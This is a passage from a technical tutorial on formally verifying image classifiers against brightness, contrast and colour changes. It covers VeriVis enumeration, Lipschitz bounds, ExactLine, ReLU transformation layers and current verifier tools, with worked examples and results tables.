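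VeriVis needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any kind of network, including commercial services that keep their networks secret. Pei and colleagues tried it on six classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted a violation whenever altering a photograph changed the classifier's top prediction. The violations in the table are averages over ten photographs.

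| | Brightness offset from −100 to 100 | Contrast factor from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings to test, at most | 200 | 32,512 |
| Time per photograph, VGG-19 | 5 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Violations, Xception (the fewest) | 21.6 | 3,218.7 |
| Violations, ResNet-50 (the most) | 43.0 | 8,596.0 |

Between about a tenth and a quarter of the settings changed the answer. Five commercial services did no better on brightness, averaging from 25.4 violations for Clarifai to 100.5 for Microsoft. Pei and colleagues did not test these services on contrast, citing network delays and cost. They report that a query to Google's service cost $0.001 and took about 0.9 seconds, so 32,512 queries would cost about $33 and take eight hours for each photograph.

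They also report that VeriVis could verify 31.7% of images on average, but that figure is for one classifier, MobileNet, under two-dimensional smoothing and similar filters, and mirror reflection. For brightness and contrast, they give only the number of violations.

The VeriVis brightness results show how much an ordinary search can miss. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a search that followed the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. This ratio measures how much of the failing region the gradient search explored, but a single violation is enough to disprove stability. The failing brightness values also formed no obvious pattern, which is more worrying for a tester. Blurring a photograph caused failures at every strength above a threshold, so testing the strongest blur would have been informative. With brightness, a classifier can be right at both ends of the range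 and wrong in the middle, as in the faulty two-pixel variant.

The list of critical values has to match how the software rounds. The fractions m/n are correct if it rounds down. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, the image changes at halfway points instead, so testing only these fractions can miss an image. Suppose two pixels have the values 254 and 255. A factor of 508/509 gives about 253.501 and 254.499, which both round to 254. The neighbouring factors on the list are 254/255, which gives (253, 254), and 1, which gives (254, 255), so testing only the listed factors would miss (254, 254). Building the list from the halfway points fixes this.

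### Counting the images for hue and for two parameters

The same kind of counting works for hue, which VeriVis does not cover. Each of the six segments of a pixel's hue path moves one channel between the pixel's smallest and largest values. If these are d steps apart, a full turn contains 6d changes. Since d is at most 255, a pixel changes at most 1,530 times. A 32 × 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, each changing at its own points in the turn, so a full turn contains at most 1,024 × 1,530 = 1,566,720 different images.

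Most photographs would produce far fewer images, because few pixels are fully saturated. The orange-brown pixel from the previous section is (204, 102, 51) on this scale, so its d is 153 and it changes 918 times. Pei and colleagues' laptop took 5.9 milliseconds per image to run VGG-19 in batches, so even the maximum of 1.6 million images would take only about two and a half hours. Unlike the count for brightness, the count for hue grows with the number of pixels. At 224 × 224 pixels the maximum is about 77 million images, which would take about five days.

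To make this a proof, the program must compute the hue shifts at which each pixel changes, sort them, and test the image at each of these shifts and in each interval between them. Testing 1.6 million evenly spaced hue shifts would not be a proof, because two changes can be much closer together than the spacing.

Changing brightness and contrast together produces far more images. Each setting is a point in a plane, with the contrast parameter c on one axis and the offset b on the other. For a given stored value x, the settings at which (1 + c)x + b crosses from one whole number to the next lie on a straight line. With 256 possible stored values and 255 crossings for each, there can be 65,280 lines. A plane cut by n lines has at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 cells. Because many of these lines are parallel, the maximum here is about 2.1 billion cells, each of which can have its own image. The same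 laptop would need almost five months for one photograph.

VeriVis handles combined transformations by pairing every critical value of one with every critical value of the other. For brightness and contrast, this would give at most about 33 million cases, but they cover every possible image only if the software rounds after each step. If it rounds only once, at the end, fractional offsets can produce images that the pairs leave out. Combinations do need their own test, because Pei and colleagues found more violations when they combined blurring, brightness and sideways shifts than they got by multiplying the counts for the separate changes.

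### Where rounding stops helping

Many programs convert a picture to decimal numbers before brightening it and never round the result, so the network receives 0.4 + b itself. The faulty variant's failing interval is about five steps wide, so tests at whole steps are sure to hit it. But if a network's margin fell below zero over less than one step, that interval could lie between two tests, and all 103 tests could pass even though the network was wrong on some of the inputs it receives.

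A computer can represent only finitely many numbers. There are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 0.4. Testing every one would be a proof for one brightness parameter in that number format, but it would take a lot of computation.

Real changes in light happen before the camera rounds its readings to whole numbers. Suppose two patches of a scene have readings of 101.6 and 102.4 before rounding. The camera stores both as 102, and software that doubles the stored values gives 204 for both. If the light changes so that the readings double, they become 203.2 and 204.8, and the camera stores 203 and 205. No brightness or contrast setting applied to the first file can produce the second photograph, because any such setting changes two equal pixels in the same way.

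This affects any proof that starts from a stored photograph, even one that covers every real value of the parameter. A verifier based on linear bounds can allow for it by letting each pixel vary by about half a step beyond the brightness change. Enumeration cannot, because even two choices for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2 to the power 3,072 images.

### A limit on how fast the margin can change

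A finite set of tests can cover unrounded values if we can bound how much the network's output changes between them. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its value changes by at most K times the distance its input moves. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) showed how to use a known K to turn a finite number of network runs into guaranteed bounds on the output.

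Take two neighbouring tests at a distance h from each other, with margins m1 and m2. Moving right from the first, the margin can fall no faster than a line of slope −K. Moving left from the second, it can fall no faster than a line of the same steepness. The margin has to stay above both lines, and they cross at a height of

(m1 + m2)/2 − K·h/2,

so this is a guaranteed lower bound for the whole gap.

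In the two-pixel example, the margin falls by 1 per unit of b until b = 0.2 and then rises by 1 per unit, so K = 1. The tests are 0.08 apart. For the original classifier, the two lowest neighbouring margins are both 0.09, so the bound for the gap between them is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. The other gaps have higher bounds. The six tests were not a proof on their own, but together with K they prove that the margin is at least 0.05 everywhere, which in this example is its exact minimum.

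For the faulty variant, the bound in the middle gap is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. This doesn't prove that a failure exists, because a function with K = 1 could pass through those two tests and stay positive, but it does show where to look. DeepGO, Ruan and colleagues' program, always places its next test at the lowest crossing point, which here is b = 0.2. The margin there is −0.01, so the variant does fail.

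Starting from the two endpoints, DeepGO's rule would need even fewer tests. The faulty variant has a margin of 0.19 at both ends, so its lines cross at b = 0.2, and the third test, made there, finds the failure. For the original classifier, the two endpoint tests are enough, because they give a lower bound of 0.25 − 0.4/2 = 0.05 on the margin, which is above zero.

This proof depends on having a valid K. The value 1 came from working out the margin by hand. A program that bounded each term separately would add the slope of 1 from the second pixel to the slope of 2 from the ReLU and get K = 3. The bound for the original classifier's middle gap would then be 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, so the six tests would no longer be a proof, though ten evenly spaced tests would be enough. A larger K is still valid, but the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to K.

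In a deep network, bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results can give a K far above the true value. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer, when the number of inputs is not fixed. A practical compromise is to compute a guaranteed upper bound that is reasonably tight. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) does this with the LipSDP method, then splits the input region wherever the resulting bounds on the output are too loose.

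With one parameter, the number of tests may be practical even if K is large. If K is 10,000 and every tested margin is above 0.5, a spacing of 0.0001 is small enough, which means about 1,000 tests over a brightness range of 0.1. With two parameters, a similar grid would need about a million tests.

DeepGO can also estimate K from the tests themselves, which can undermine the proof. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring tests and multiplies it by a number greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues justify this by showing that the estimate exceeds the true K in the limit of infinitely many tests, but the program stops after finitely many. On the faulty variant, tests at b = 0 and b = 0.4 both give 0.19. The slope between them is zero, so the estimated K is zero whatever the multiplier. The calculation then gives a lower bound of 0.19, although the network's true minimum is −0.01.

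More starting tests would make such an error less likely, but the steepest part may still lie between the tests. Any estimate based only on tests has this weakness, which Mohapatra and colleagues describe. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same updating rule. Its results, like DeepGO's, are proofs only where something other than the sampled slopes guarantees K.

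With a guaranteed K, the method works for sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers as well as ReLUs, and the number of tests depends on K and the number of parameters, not directly on the number of neurons. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on networks with up to 19 layers. The same principle can bound individual pixel values instead of the network's output, as *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does for geometric changes.

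### Cutting the line where the network bends

For a ReLU network, we can compute where the slope changes, so we don't need to estimate the slope. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where the network changes from one linear function to another.

The algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time. A layer of weighted sums keeps a straight line straight, so it adds no cuts. At a ReLU layer, each neuron's input changes linearly along the line and can cross zero at most once. If the input starts at q and ends at r, the crossing is at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along, and the algorithm cuts the line there if that fraction lies between 0 and 1. Each piece is still straight after the ReLUs, and the algorithm repeats the process on every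 piece at the next layer.

Once all the cuts are made, every class score is a linear function on each piece. The margin between the correct class's score and any other score is then linear too, so its minimum is at one end of the piece. If every margin is positive at all the cut points and at both ends of the original line, it is positive everywhere on the line. Like testing, this last step checks finitely many settings, but the network's weights determine which settings to check.

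In the two-pixel example, the neuron's input rises from −0.2 at b = 0 to 0.2 at b = 0.4, crossing zero at b = 0.2. The original classifier's margins at b = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.25, which proves stability. The faulty variant's margins are 0.19, −0.01 and 0.19, and the negative value at b = 0.2 reveals the failure.

The pieces also give the exact point at which stability ends. As the contrast about zero rises from c = 0 to c = 0.7 in the original classifier, the ReLU bends at c = 0.5 and the second pixel reaches its limit of 1 at c = 2/3. The margins at 0, 0.5, 2/3 and 0.7 are 0.25, −0.05, about −0.017 and 0.01. Interpolating along the first piece shows that failures start at c = 5/12, or about 0.417. The margin becomes positive again at 0.6875, on the last piece, so testing only c = 0 and c = 0.7 would miss the failures between them.

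Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to a network from the ACAS Xu family, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. They varied the distance to another aircraft approaching head-on. In one part of the range, the network advised a weak left turn at every sampled distance, but ExactLine found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn. When they repeated the analysis along many lines, they also found a region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could cause the network to advise a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Denser sampling would have found these regions too, but nothing in the sampled results showed that it was needed.

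### From a straight line to a hue shift

The published version of ExactLine works on a straight line between two inputs, so it covers a change in brightness or contrast until a pixel reaches 0 or 1. For a hue shift, one could run the algorithm separately on each straight segment of the path.

A simpler method works for any one-parameter change that ReLUs can reproduce exactly. We place the transformation in front of the classifier as extra layers, which the next section explains how to build, and treat the parameter as the only input. The parameter's range is a straight line even if the images follow a curved path in pixel space. ExactLine then finds the corners of the transformation in the first layers and the bends of the classifier in the later ones. For a 32 × 32 picture and a hue shift from 0 to 1, the transformation's corners alone can divide the range into up to 1,025 pieces.

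*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of a wildfire detector, uses a network whose only input is a single number s, the intensity of the fire. A linear layer in front of the detector adds s times an image of the fire to a background image. The project used general verifiers, but ExactLine would also suit this problem if the detector uses only ReLUs, max-pooling and weighted sums.

The exactness depends on every layer being piecewise linear. A hue shift in the OkLCh colour space follows a smooth curve that no finite number of straight pieces can match exactly. The same is true when a single parameter t changes the brightness and then the contrast, because the result contains a t² term. Replacing such a curve with straight segments gives a proof only if one also bounds the error.

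### How many pieces there can be

Each neuron in a ReLU layer can cut a piece once, so a layer with d neurons can turn one piece into d + 1, and l such layers can turn it into (d + 1)^l. Two layers of 100 neurons can produce 10,201 pieces, which is easy to handle, but five layers of 1,000 neurons can produce about 10^15, which is too many to check.

The number of pieces can grow this fast. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with a single input and four neurons in each layer that has 4 to the power L pieces after L layers. With twenty layers, it has only 80 neurons but about a trillion pieces. That network was designed to have many pieces, though, and ordinary networks have fewer. For networks with random weights, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the average number of pieces along a line or a curve grows in proportion to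 the number of neurons, with no exponential growth in depth. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) shows more precisely that extremely wide random networks with one input have an expected number of pieces approximately equal to the number of neurons.

Training changes the weights, so measurements on trained networks are better evidence. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured something close to what a contrast certificate needs. For three CIFAR-10 classifiers, they drew a line from a completely black image to each test photograph. Every image on that line is the photograph multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so the line is a contrast change in the sense used here. The lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces for the three classifiers, excluding some images that were outliers in their main experiment. Checking the margin at 14,100 points takes a modern computer very little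 time and would cover every unrounded value, which VeriVis's list of up to 65,536 contrast factors does not.

They report that ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so the networks people most want to certify may be the easiest to divide into pieces. On large ImageNet networks the program took over an hour, mainly because of their max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch. Storing the intermediate results for thousands of cut points could require hundreds of gigabytes, so the program had to divide the line to save memory. It also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which places each cut slightly off its true position. This error is unlikely to matter when the smallest margin is 0.05, but it could when that margin is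 close to zero.

No algorithm is likely to be fast in the worst case. Froese and colleagues prove that when the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive is NP-hard, even if the network has only one input. Deciding whether a failure exists is the same kind of problem, applied to the margin with its sign reversed. For a fixed number of layers, the time needed to list all the pieces grows at most as the network's width raised to a constant power, which is the number of hidden layers times the number of parameters. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method can do much better in the worst case.

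The number of pieces can grow steeply with the number of parameters. When brightness and contrast vary together, the range is a rectangle, the pieces are polygons, and the lowest margin on each polygon is at one of its corners. A single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can divide a line into 1,001 pieces and a plane into 500,501. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the upper bound on the number of pieces is on the order of a million with one parameter and a trillion with two. ExactLine handles only lines, and Sotoudeh and Thakur left higher dimensions to future work. They suggested running it along selected lines to look for failures quickly before starting a slower verifier on the whole region.

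## Turning the transformation into network layers

ExactLine works along one line at a time, and some networks have too many linear pieces along a line for it to list them all. For two parameters, or for such a network, we need a general verifier based on linear bounds. It accepts a network and a box of inputs, so we first have to express the image family in that form. We can allow every pixel the same range of change, give each pixel its own interval, or put the transformation in front of the classifier as extra layers, with its parameters as the only inputs.

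### Two kinds of box, and a layer

To build a uniform pixel box, we find the largest change that any pixel undergoes within the parameter range and allow every pixel to change by that much. This box is larger than necessary if some pixels change more than others. As the hue shift applied to the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) increases from 0 to 2/3, its green value rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and its red and blue values stay fixed. A uniform box would let all three vary by 0.4. It would also let grey pixels vary by 0.4, although a hue shift does not change them.

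Giving each pixel value its own interval avoids this waste. For the orange-brown pixel alone, the intervals contain exactly the colours that the shift produces. When more than one value changes, though, the intervals also allow combinations that never occur.

In the two-pixel example, brightness changes both pixels equally, so the two kinds of box are the same. As shown earlier, the box for offsets from 0 to 0.4 contains images that no brightness change can produce, such as (0.5, 1.0), where the margin is −0.15. A perfect verifier would correctly report such a failure for the box, even though it is irrelevant to brightness. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call such results spurious counterexamples.

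For offsets up to B, where B is at most 0.4, the lowest margin in the box is 0.25 − B, so the box can prove stability only when B is less than 0.25. The classifier is actually stable for every positive offset. Its margin never falls below 0.05 as b goes from 0 to 0.4, and then it rises because the second pixel stays at 1 while the first keeps getting brighter.

A transformation layer preserves the relationship between the two pixels. Here it computes x1 = 0.4 + b and x2 = 0.6 + b from the single input b and passes them to the classifier. The verifier then checks values of b from 0 to 0.4. Any failure it finds is a brightness offset that we can apply to the photograph to see the resulting image.

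The benefit comes at the last step of linear bound propagation, when the verifier has a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the program minimizes this bound over a box by using the lower end of an input's interval if the input's weight is positive and the upper end if it is negative. With the slope α = 0.5, the two-pixel bound is 0.25 + x1 − x2. Its minimum over the pixel box is 0.25 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.35, compared with the 0.05 found earlier by treating both pixels as functions of b.

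Suppose the bound has weights a1, a2, … on the pixel values, and the brightness offset can be up to r in either direction. The bound can drop by r(|a1| + |a2| + …) over the box, but by only r|a1 + a2 + …| along the brightness line, where positive and negative weights cancel. If the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image were similar in size and had random signs, the first drop would typically be about √3,072 ≈ 55 times the second. The signs in a trained network aren't random, so this is a rough guide, but it shows that the encoding alone can produce a large gain.

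### Writing the changes with ReLUs

Mohapatra and colleagues call their transformation layers SP-layers, for "semantic perturbation". They build the colour layers from ReLUs, which every verifier discussed here can handle. This works because any continuous curve made of straight segments equals the line through its first segment plus one ReLU at each corner, multiplied by the change in slope there. We write σk(z) for ReLU(z − k), which is zero until z reaches k and then rises with slope 1.

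The clip function is flat below 0, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and is flat again above 1. The slope changes by +1 at 0 and by −1 at 1, so

clip(z, 0, 1) = σ0(z) − σ1(z).

At z = 0.68 this gives 0.68 − 0 = 0.68. At z = 1.02 it gives 1.02 − 0.02 = 1, and at z = −0.1 it gives 0.

For brightness and contrast, z is (1 + c)x + b. The pixel value x is fixed by the photograph, so z is a weighted sum of the parameters b and c, with weights 1 and x, plus the constant x. Each pixel value needs two ReLUs, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Most of them don't reduce the verifier's precision, because their inputs keep the same sign over the whole range of b and c. Only pixel values that reach 0 or 1 within that range add error.

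If no pixel value leaves its allowed range, we can drop the clip and merge the change into the classifier's first layer. For each neuron there, the weight of b is the sum of its pixel weights, and the weight of c is the sum of each pixel weight times that pixel's original value. This reduces a first layer with 2,048 neurons and 3,072 inputs from 6.3 million weights to 4,096.

#### Hue

For hue, the slopes come from the table of colours given earlier. The red entry is 1 until h′ = 1, falls to 0 at h′ = 2, stays there until h′ = 4, and climbs back to 1 at h′ = 5. Its slope therefore changes by −1 at 1, +1 at 2, +1 at 4 and −1 at 5. The slope changes for green and blue are found the same way.

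| Channel | ReLU form, for h′ from 0 to 6 | At h′ = 4/3 | At h′ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 − σ1 + σ2 + σ4 − σ5 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Green | σ0 − σ1 − σ3 + σ4 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | σ2 − σ3 − σ5 + σ6 | 0 | 1 |

Both sample columns agree with the original table. The layer then multiplies each value by the pixel's colour range d and adds the pixel's smallest component m. For the orange-brown pixel shifted by 1, h′ is 4/3, d is 0.6 and m is 0.2, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), the yellowish green calculated earlier.

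These forms give wrong colors outside the interval from 0 to 6. Below 0 they always give pure red, as if the hue were clamped at 0. Above 6, shifting a magenta pixel from hue 5 to hue 7 gives red when it should give yellow. Ordinary code prevents these errors by taking the remainder after division by 6, but a sum of ReLUs cannot reproduce the remainder's jump from 6 to 0 because the sum is continuous.

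The colour changes continuously even where the remainder jumps, so we can replace the remainder with more ReLUs. The corners repeat every 6 units. For red, the next corners add the terms −σ7, +σ8, +σ10 and −σ11. If the range includes negative shifts, we can add 6 to every starting hue, which leaves the colours unchanged and keeps h′ positive for shifts down to −6.

Within any hue range one unit wide, each pixel passes at most one corner, so at most one of its ReLUs changes slope. Over wider ranges, the errors of several ReLUs can add up. As h′ goes from 0.5 to 2.5, the red entry is 1 − σ1 + σ2 and never drops below 0. But when the verifier encloses the two ReLUs separately, its best lower bound is −0.125, so it must allow for red values lower than any hue shift can produce. To avoid this, we could define the whole red curve as a single activation function and supply two lines that enclose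 it. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the verifiers they use need only such lines, whatever the function's shape.

#### Saturation and lightness

To change the saturation, the layer computes σ0(s′) − σ1(s′), where s′ = s + t. For the red channel, it multiplies this difference by (R − l)/s and adds l. It does the same for green and blue with their own multipliers. For the orange-brown pixel, the red, green and blue multipliers are 0.5, −1/6 and −0.5. At s′ = 0.8, the RGB value is about (0.9, 0.37, 0.1), as before. At s′ = 1.3, the saturation is clipped to 1, and the RGB value is about (1, 0.33, 0).

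We calculate these multipliers once, when we build the layer. For a grey pixel they are 0/0, so we set them to 0, which leaves the pixel grey. Otherwise, an undefined number would enter the network and invalidate every bound that depends on it.

Lightness needs two functions of l′ = l + t. One is the clipped lightness, σ0(l′) − σ1(l′). The other is 1 − |2l′ − 1| with l′ clipped, which limits how vivid the colour can be at that lightness. It rises from 0 at black to 1 at l′ = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at white. As a function of 2l′, its slope changes by +1 at 0, −2 at 1 and +1 at 2, so the correct form is

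σ0(2l′) − 2σ1(2l′) + σ2(2l′).

The paper by Mohapatra and colleagues prints a different expression, 1 − σ0(2l′) + 2σ1(2l′) − σ2(2l′), which equals one minus the intended value.

| l′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correct ReLU form | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Printed ReLU form | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The two forms agree at lightnesses of 0.25 and 0.75, so a check at only one of those values would miss the error. With the correct form, raising the orange-brown pixel's lightness by 0.2 gives 0.6 × (0.3, −0.1, −0.3) + 0.7 = (0.88, 0.64, 0.52). The printed form turns the pixel grey even with no change in lightness, because the pixel's original lightness is 0.5, where the expression is 0. The mistake is probably confined to the printed formula, because a layer built from it would have distorted most photographs at a shift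 of zero, and the lightness results below would be hard to explain.

A simple first test for any transformation layer is to set the parameter to zero and check whether the output is the original photograph. We can then compare the layer with ordinary image-processing code at a few settings on each side of every corner.

Removing duplicate ReLUs also helps. Since σ0(2l′) is 2σ0(l′) and σ2(2l′) is 2σ1(l′), the two lightness functions can share three ReLUs per pixel, with corners at l′ = 0, 0.5 and 1. A verifier that encloses two copies of the same ReLU separately may use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other. Merging the copies removes that source of error.

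### How much the layer gains

Mohapatra and colleagues compared the three encodings on 200 random test images, each with one randomly chosen wrong class. They used CROWN for fully connected networks and CNN-Cert, a related method, for convolutional ones. For the boxes, they used binary search to find the largest shift the verifier could prove safe. The attack bounds come from a grid search. In the table, "6 × 2048" means six layers with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, and all values are averages. Hue is in units of 60 degrees, while saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

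| Change and network | Uniform box | Separate intervals | Layer | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 1.456 |
| Hue, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.964 |
| Hue, traffic signs, 4 × 256 | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.388 |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.342 |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.404 |
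| Saturation, traffic signs, 4 × 256 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.444 |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.263 |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.303 |
| Lightness, traffic signs, 4 × 256 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.365 |

In the first row, the uniform box certifies a hue shift of about 0.2 degrees, which is too small to see. Separate intervals certify 1.7 degrees, and the layer certifies 21 degrees, slightly more than the 18-degree default in the robotics software that Watanabe and colleagues used. All three cases use the same verifier and classifier.

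The lightness results for the uniform box are even weaker. A shift of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so such a certificate guarantees almost nothing for a photograph if the software rounds its values to whole numbers.

Across the table, the layer's certified ranges are roughly 40 to 110 times those of the uniform box and 8 to 47 times those of separate intervals. These ratios are calculated directly from the bounds. The paper's improvement factors are harder to use because, for the layer without splitting, they equal the ratio minus one in the CIFAR-10 rows but the ratio itself in the traffic-sign rows. The paper's introduction reports a gain of two to three orders of magnitude over the baselines, which is more than the table supports.

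The layer still falls well short of the attack bound in most rows. On these networks it certifies 20% to 32% of that bound for hue, 18% to 37% for lightness, and 30% to 86% for saturation. Saturation may do better because each pixel moves in a straight line until it becomes fully grey or fully saturated, whereas hue and lightness paths can bend partway through the range.

When the attack bound is far above the certified range, the proof may be weak, or the grid search may have missed a closer failure. For hue on the 6 × 2048 network, the weak proof accounts for more than half the gap, because splitting the range raised the certified value from 0.347 to 0.974.

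Training made little difference to these results. With the layer, the certified hue range was 0.785 for the traffic-sign network trained on hue-shifted images and 0.771 for the ordinary network.

### Memory

For fully connected classifiers, Mohapatra and colleagues built the transformation from fully connected layers, which store a weight for every pair of input and output, even though each pixel's colour change depends only on that pixel. For convolutional classifiers, they used modified convolutions with separate weights at each position, because each pixel starts from its own hue.

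Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen calculated how much memory a dense layer would need for ImageNet photographs, which have 224 × 224 pixels. With one intermediate number per pixel, the layer connects 50,176 numbers to 150,528 colour values, so it has about 7.6 billion weights and needs over 60 GB at eight bytes per weight. Using a separate neuron for each of the seven hue ReLUs would multiply this by seven. The same layer for a CIFAR-10 image has 3.1 million weights and needs about 25 MB, so memory isn't a problem for small images.

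Nearly all of these weights are zero. Each intermediate number affects only the three colour values of its own pixel, so only one weight in 50,176 can be non-zero. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used sparse layers, which store only the non-zero weights, in their system VeeP. This let them run colour changes on ImageNet classifiers with up to 600,000 neurons, although they also had to split the parameter range into many parts.

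They also had to change the classifier. GPUPoly, the verifier inside VeeP, did not support max-pooling, so they replaced the max-pooling layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, with convolutions. The certificates apply to this modified network, which they trained themselves, and not to the usual AlexNet.

In a modern framework, we can skip the weight matrix. For hue, the program stores each pixel's starting hue, colour range and smallest component, adds t to all the hues at once, and applies the ReLUs to the whole array. For an ImageNet photograph, this means storing about 150,000 numbers. The verifier also needs memory for its bounds, which can take up more space than these numbers when the classifier is deep.

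### Giving the composed network to a current verifier

The original code, *Semantify-NN* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020), is now awkward to run because the versions its repository lists as tested are TensorFlow 1.10 and 1.12. Rewriting the layer in PyTorch is usually easier, since α,β-CROWN accepts any PyTorch model built from operations it supports.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains the verifier's interface with examples from control engineering, and the same steps work for an image. We write a model that takes the parameter t, computes the transformed photograph, runs the classifier on it, and subtracts every other class's score from the correct class's score. We then declare t as the input, give its range, and require every output to be positive. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". For brightness and contrast together,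 the model takes two inputs and the range is a rectangle.

Many classifiers rescale their input before the first layer, for example by subtracting an average colour. The transformation has to come before this step because the colour formulas assume values from 0 to 1. The model should contain the photograph as a constant.

The tutorial's list of supported operations includes addition, multiplication, absolute value, minimum, maximum and ReLU, which cover all the changes described above. It does not include the remainder operation, so a hue layer copied from ordinary image code would probably fail to load. Repeating the corners avoids the need for that operation.

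Multiplying two parameters is allowed but costs precision. If the contrast change comes after the brightness change, the image contains the product cb. The verifier bounds a product between planes known as McCormick envelopes. When c is at most 0.05 in size and b at most 0.1, one of these planes is

cb ≥ −0.1c − 0.05b − 0.005.

At c = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the true product is 0.005 and the plane gives −0.015. The error of 0.02 is about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Treating (1 + c)b as the brightness offset, as suggested earlier, avoids this error.

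To account for the camera's rounding, we add an extra input to every pixel value, and each of these inputs can vary by half a step. In the two-pixel example, this lowers the smallest margin from 0.05 to about 0.046, so the proof still holds. A CIFAR-10 photograph then has 3,073 inputs instead of one. Linear bounds can handle that many, but splitting the range of every input is no longer practical.

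To use other verifiers, we can export the composed model in ONNX, a standard file format for networks, and write the property in VNN-LIB, the standard format for specifications. A VNN-LIB file describes a failure, which in the two-pixel example is an input between 0 and 0.4 that makes the margin zero or less. If a verifier returns "unsat", it has proved that no such input exists. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, new in 2026, can express nonlinear operations and properties of several networks at once, so in principle the transformation could be kept in a separate file. However, a single network with a plain interval as input is safer, because some tools fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained constructs they did not recognize.

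NNV can describe brightness and contrast without an extra layer. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines NNV's input sets, called star sets, as a fixed image plus multiples of other images, with linear limits on the multiples. In the two-pixel example, the fixed image is (0.4, 0.6), the other image is (1, 1), and its multiple runs from 0 to 0.4, which gives exactly the line of brightened images. Contrast would add the photograph itself as another image, with c as its multiple. A single star set can't represent a bent path, so clipping and hue shifts still need ReLUs.

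### Recent uses of composed networks

Several problems in the 2026 verification competition have this structure. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator takes five inputs, the requested distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of up to 64 × 64 pixels. A second network uses the picture to estimate the car's distance, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, an image generator feeds a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the combined network has four inputs.

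In both benchmarks, a trained generator replaces the colour formula. This extends the approach to changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as a different background, but it weakens the guarantee. The proof covers only the pictures the generator produces, which may differ from what a camera would record. With a brightness formula, the proof covers exactly the stated change, although the formula may still be a poor model of real light.

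*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the learned approach to brightness. Its system, SEVIN, learns a compact numerical description of images from a car's front camera, including copies with brightness altered by a random factor of up to 0.2 in either direction. It then verifies the driving network over regions of that description. For a plain brightness change, an explicit layer is simpler and gives a guarantee about a known formula. SEVIN's approach makes more sense when the images to be covered include many different road scenes, not just altered copies of one photograph.

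Work on geometric changes has also produced an alternative to exact layers. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) contrasts Semantify-NN with DeepG, which bounds each transformed pixel between two linear functions of the parameters. DeepG finds these functions by sampling, then refines them until they are valid over the whole range. Such bounds offer no benefit for brightness and contrast before clipping, because the exact formula is already linear.

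## Splitting the parameter range to tighten the proof

Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average hue shift of 21 degrees on their 6 × 2048 CIFAR-10 network with a transformation layer alone, while the nearest failures they found were 87 degrees away on average. Splitting the range into smaller pieces and running the same verifier on each raised the certified shift to 58 degrees.

A single pass over a wide parameter range can fail because the linear bounds on the ReLUs are too loose, or because it requires proving more than the property itself and the extra part may be false. Splitting the range helps in both cases.

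### Lines that are too loose

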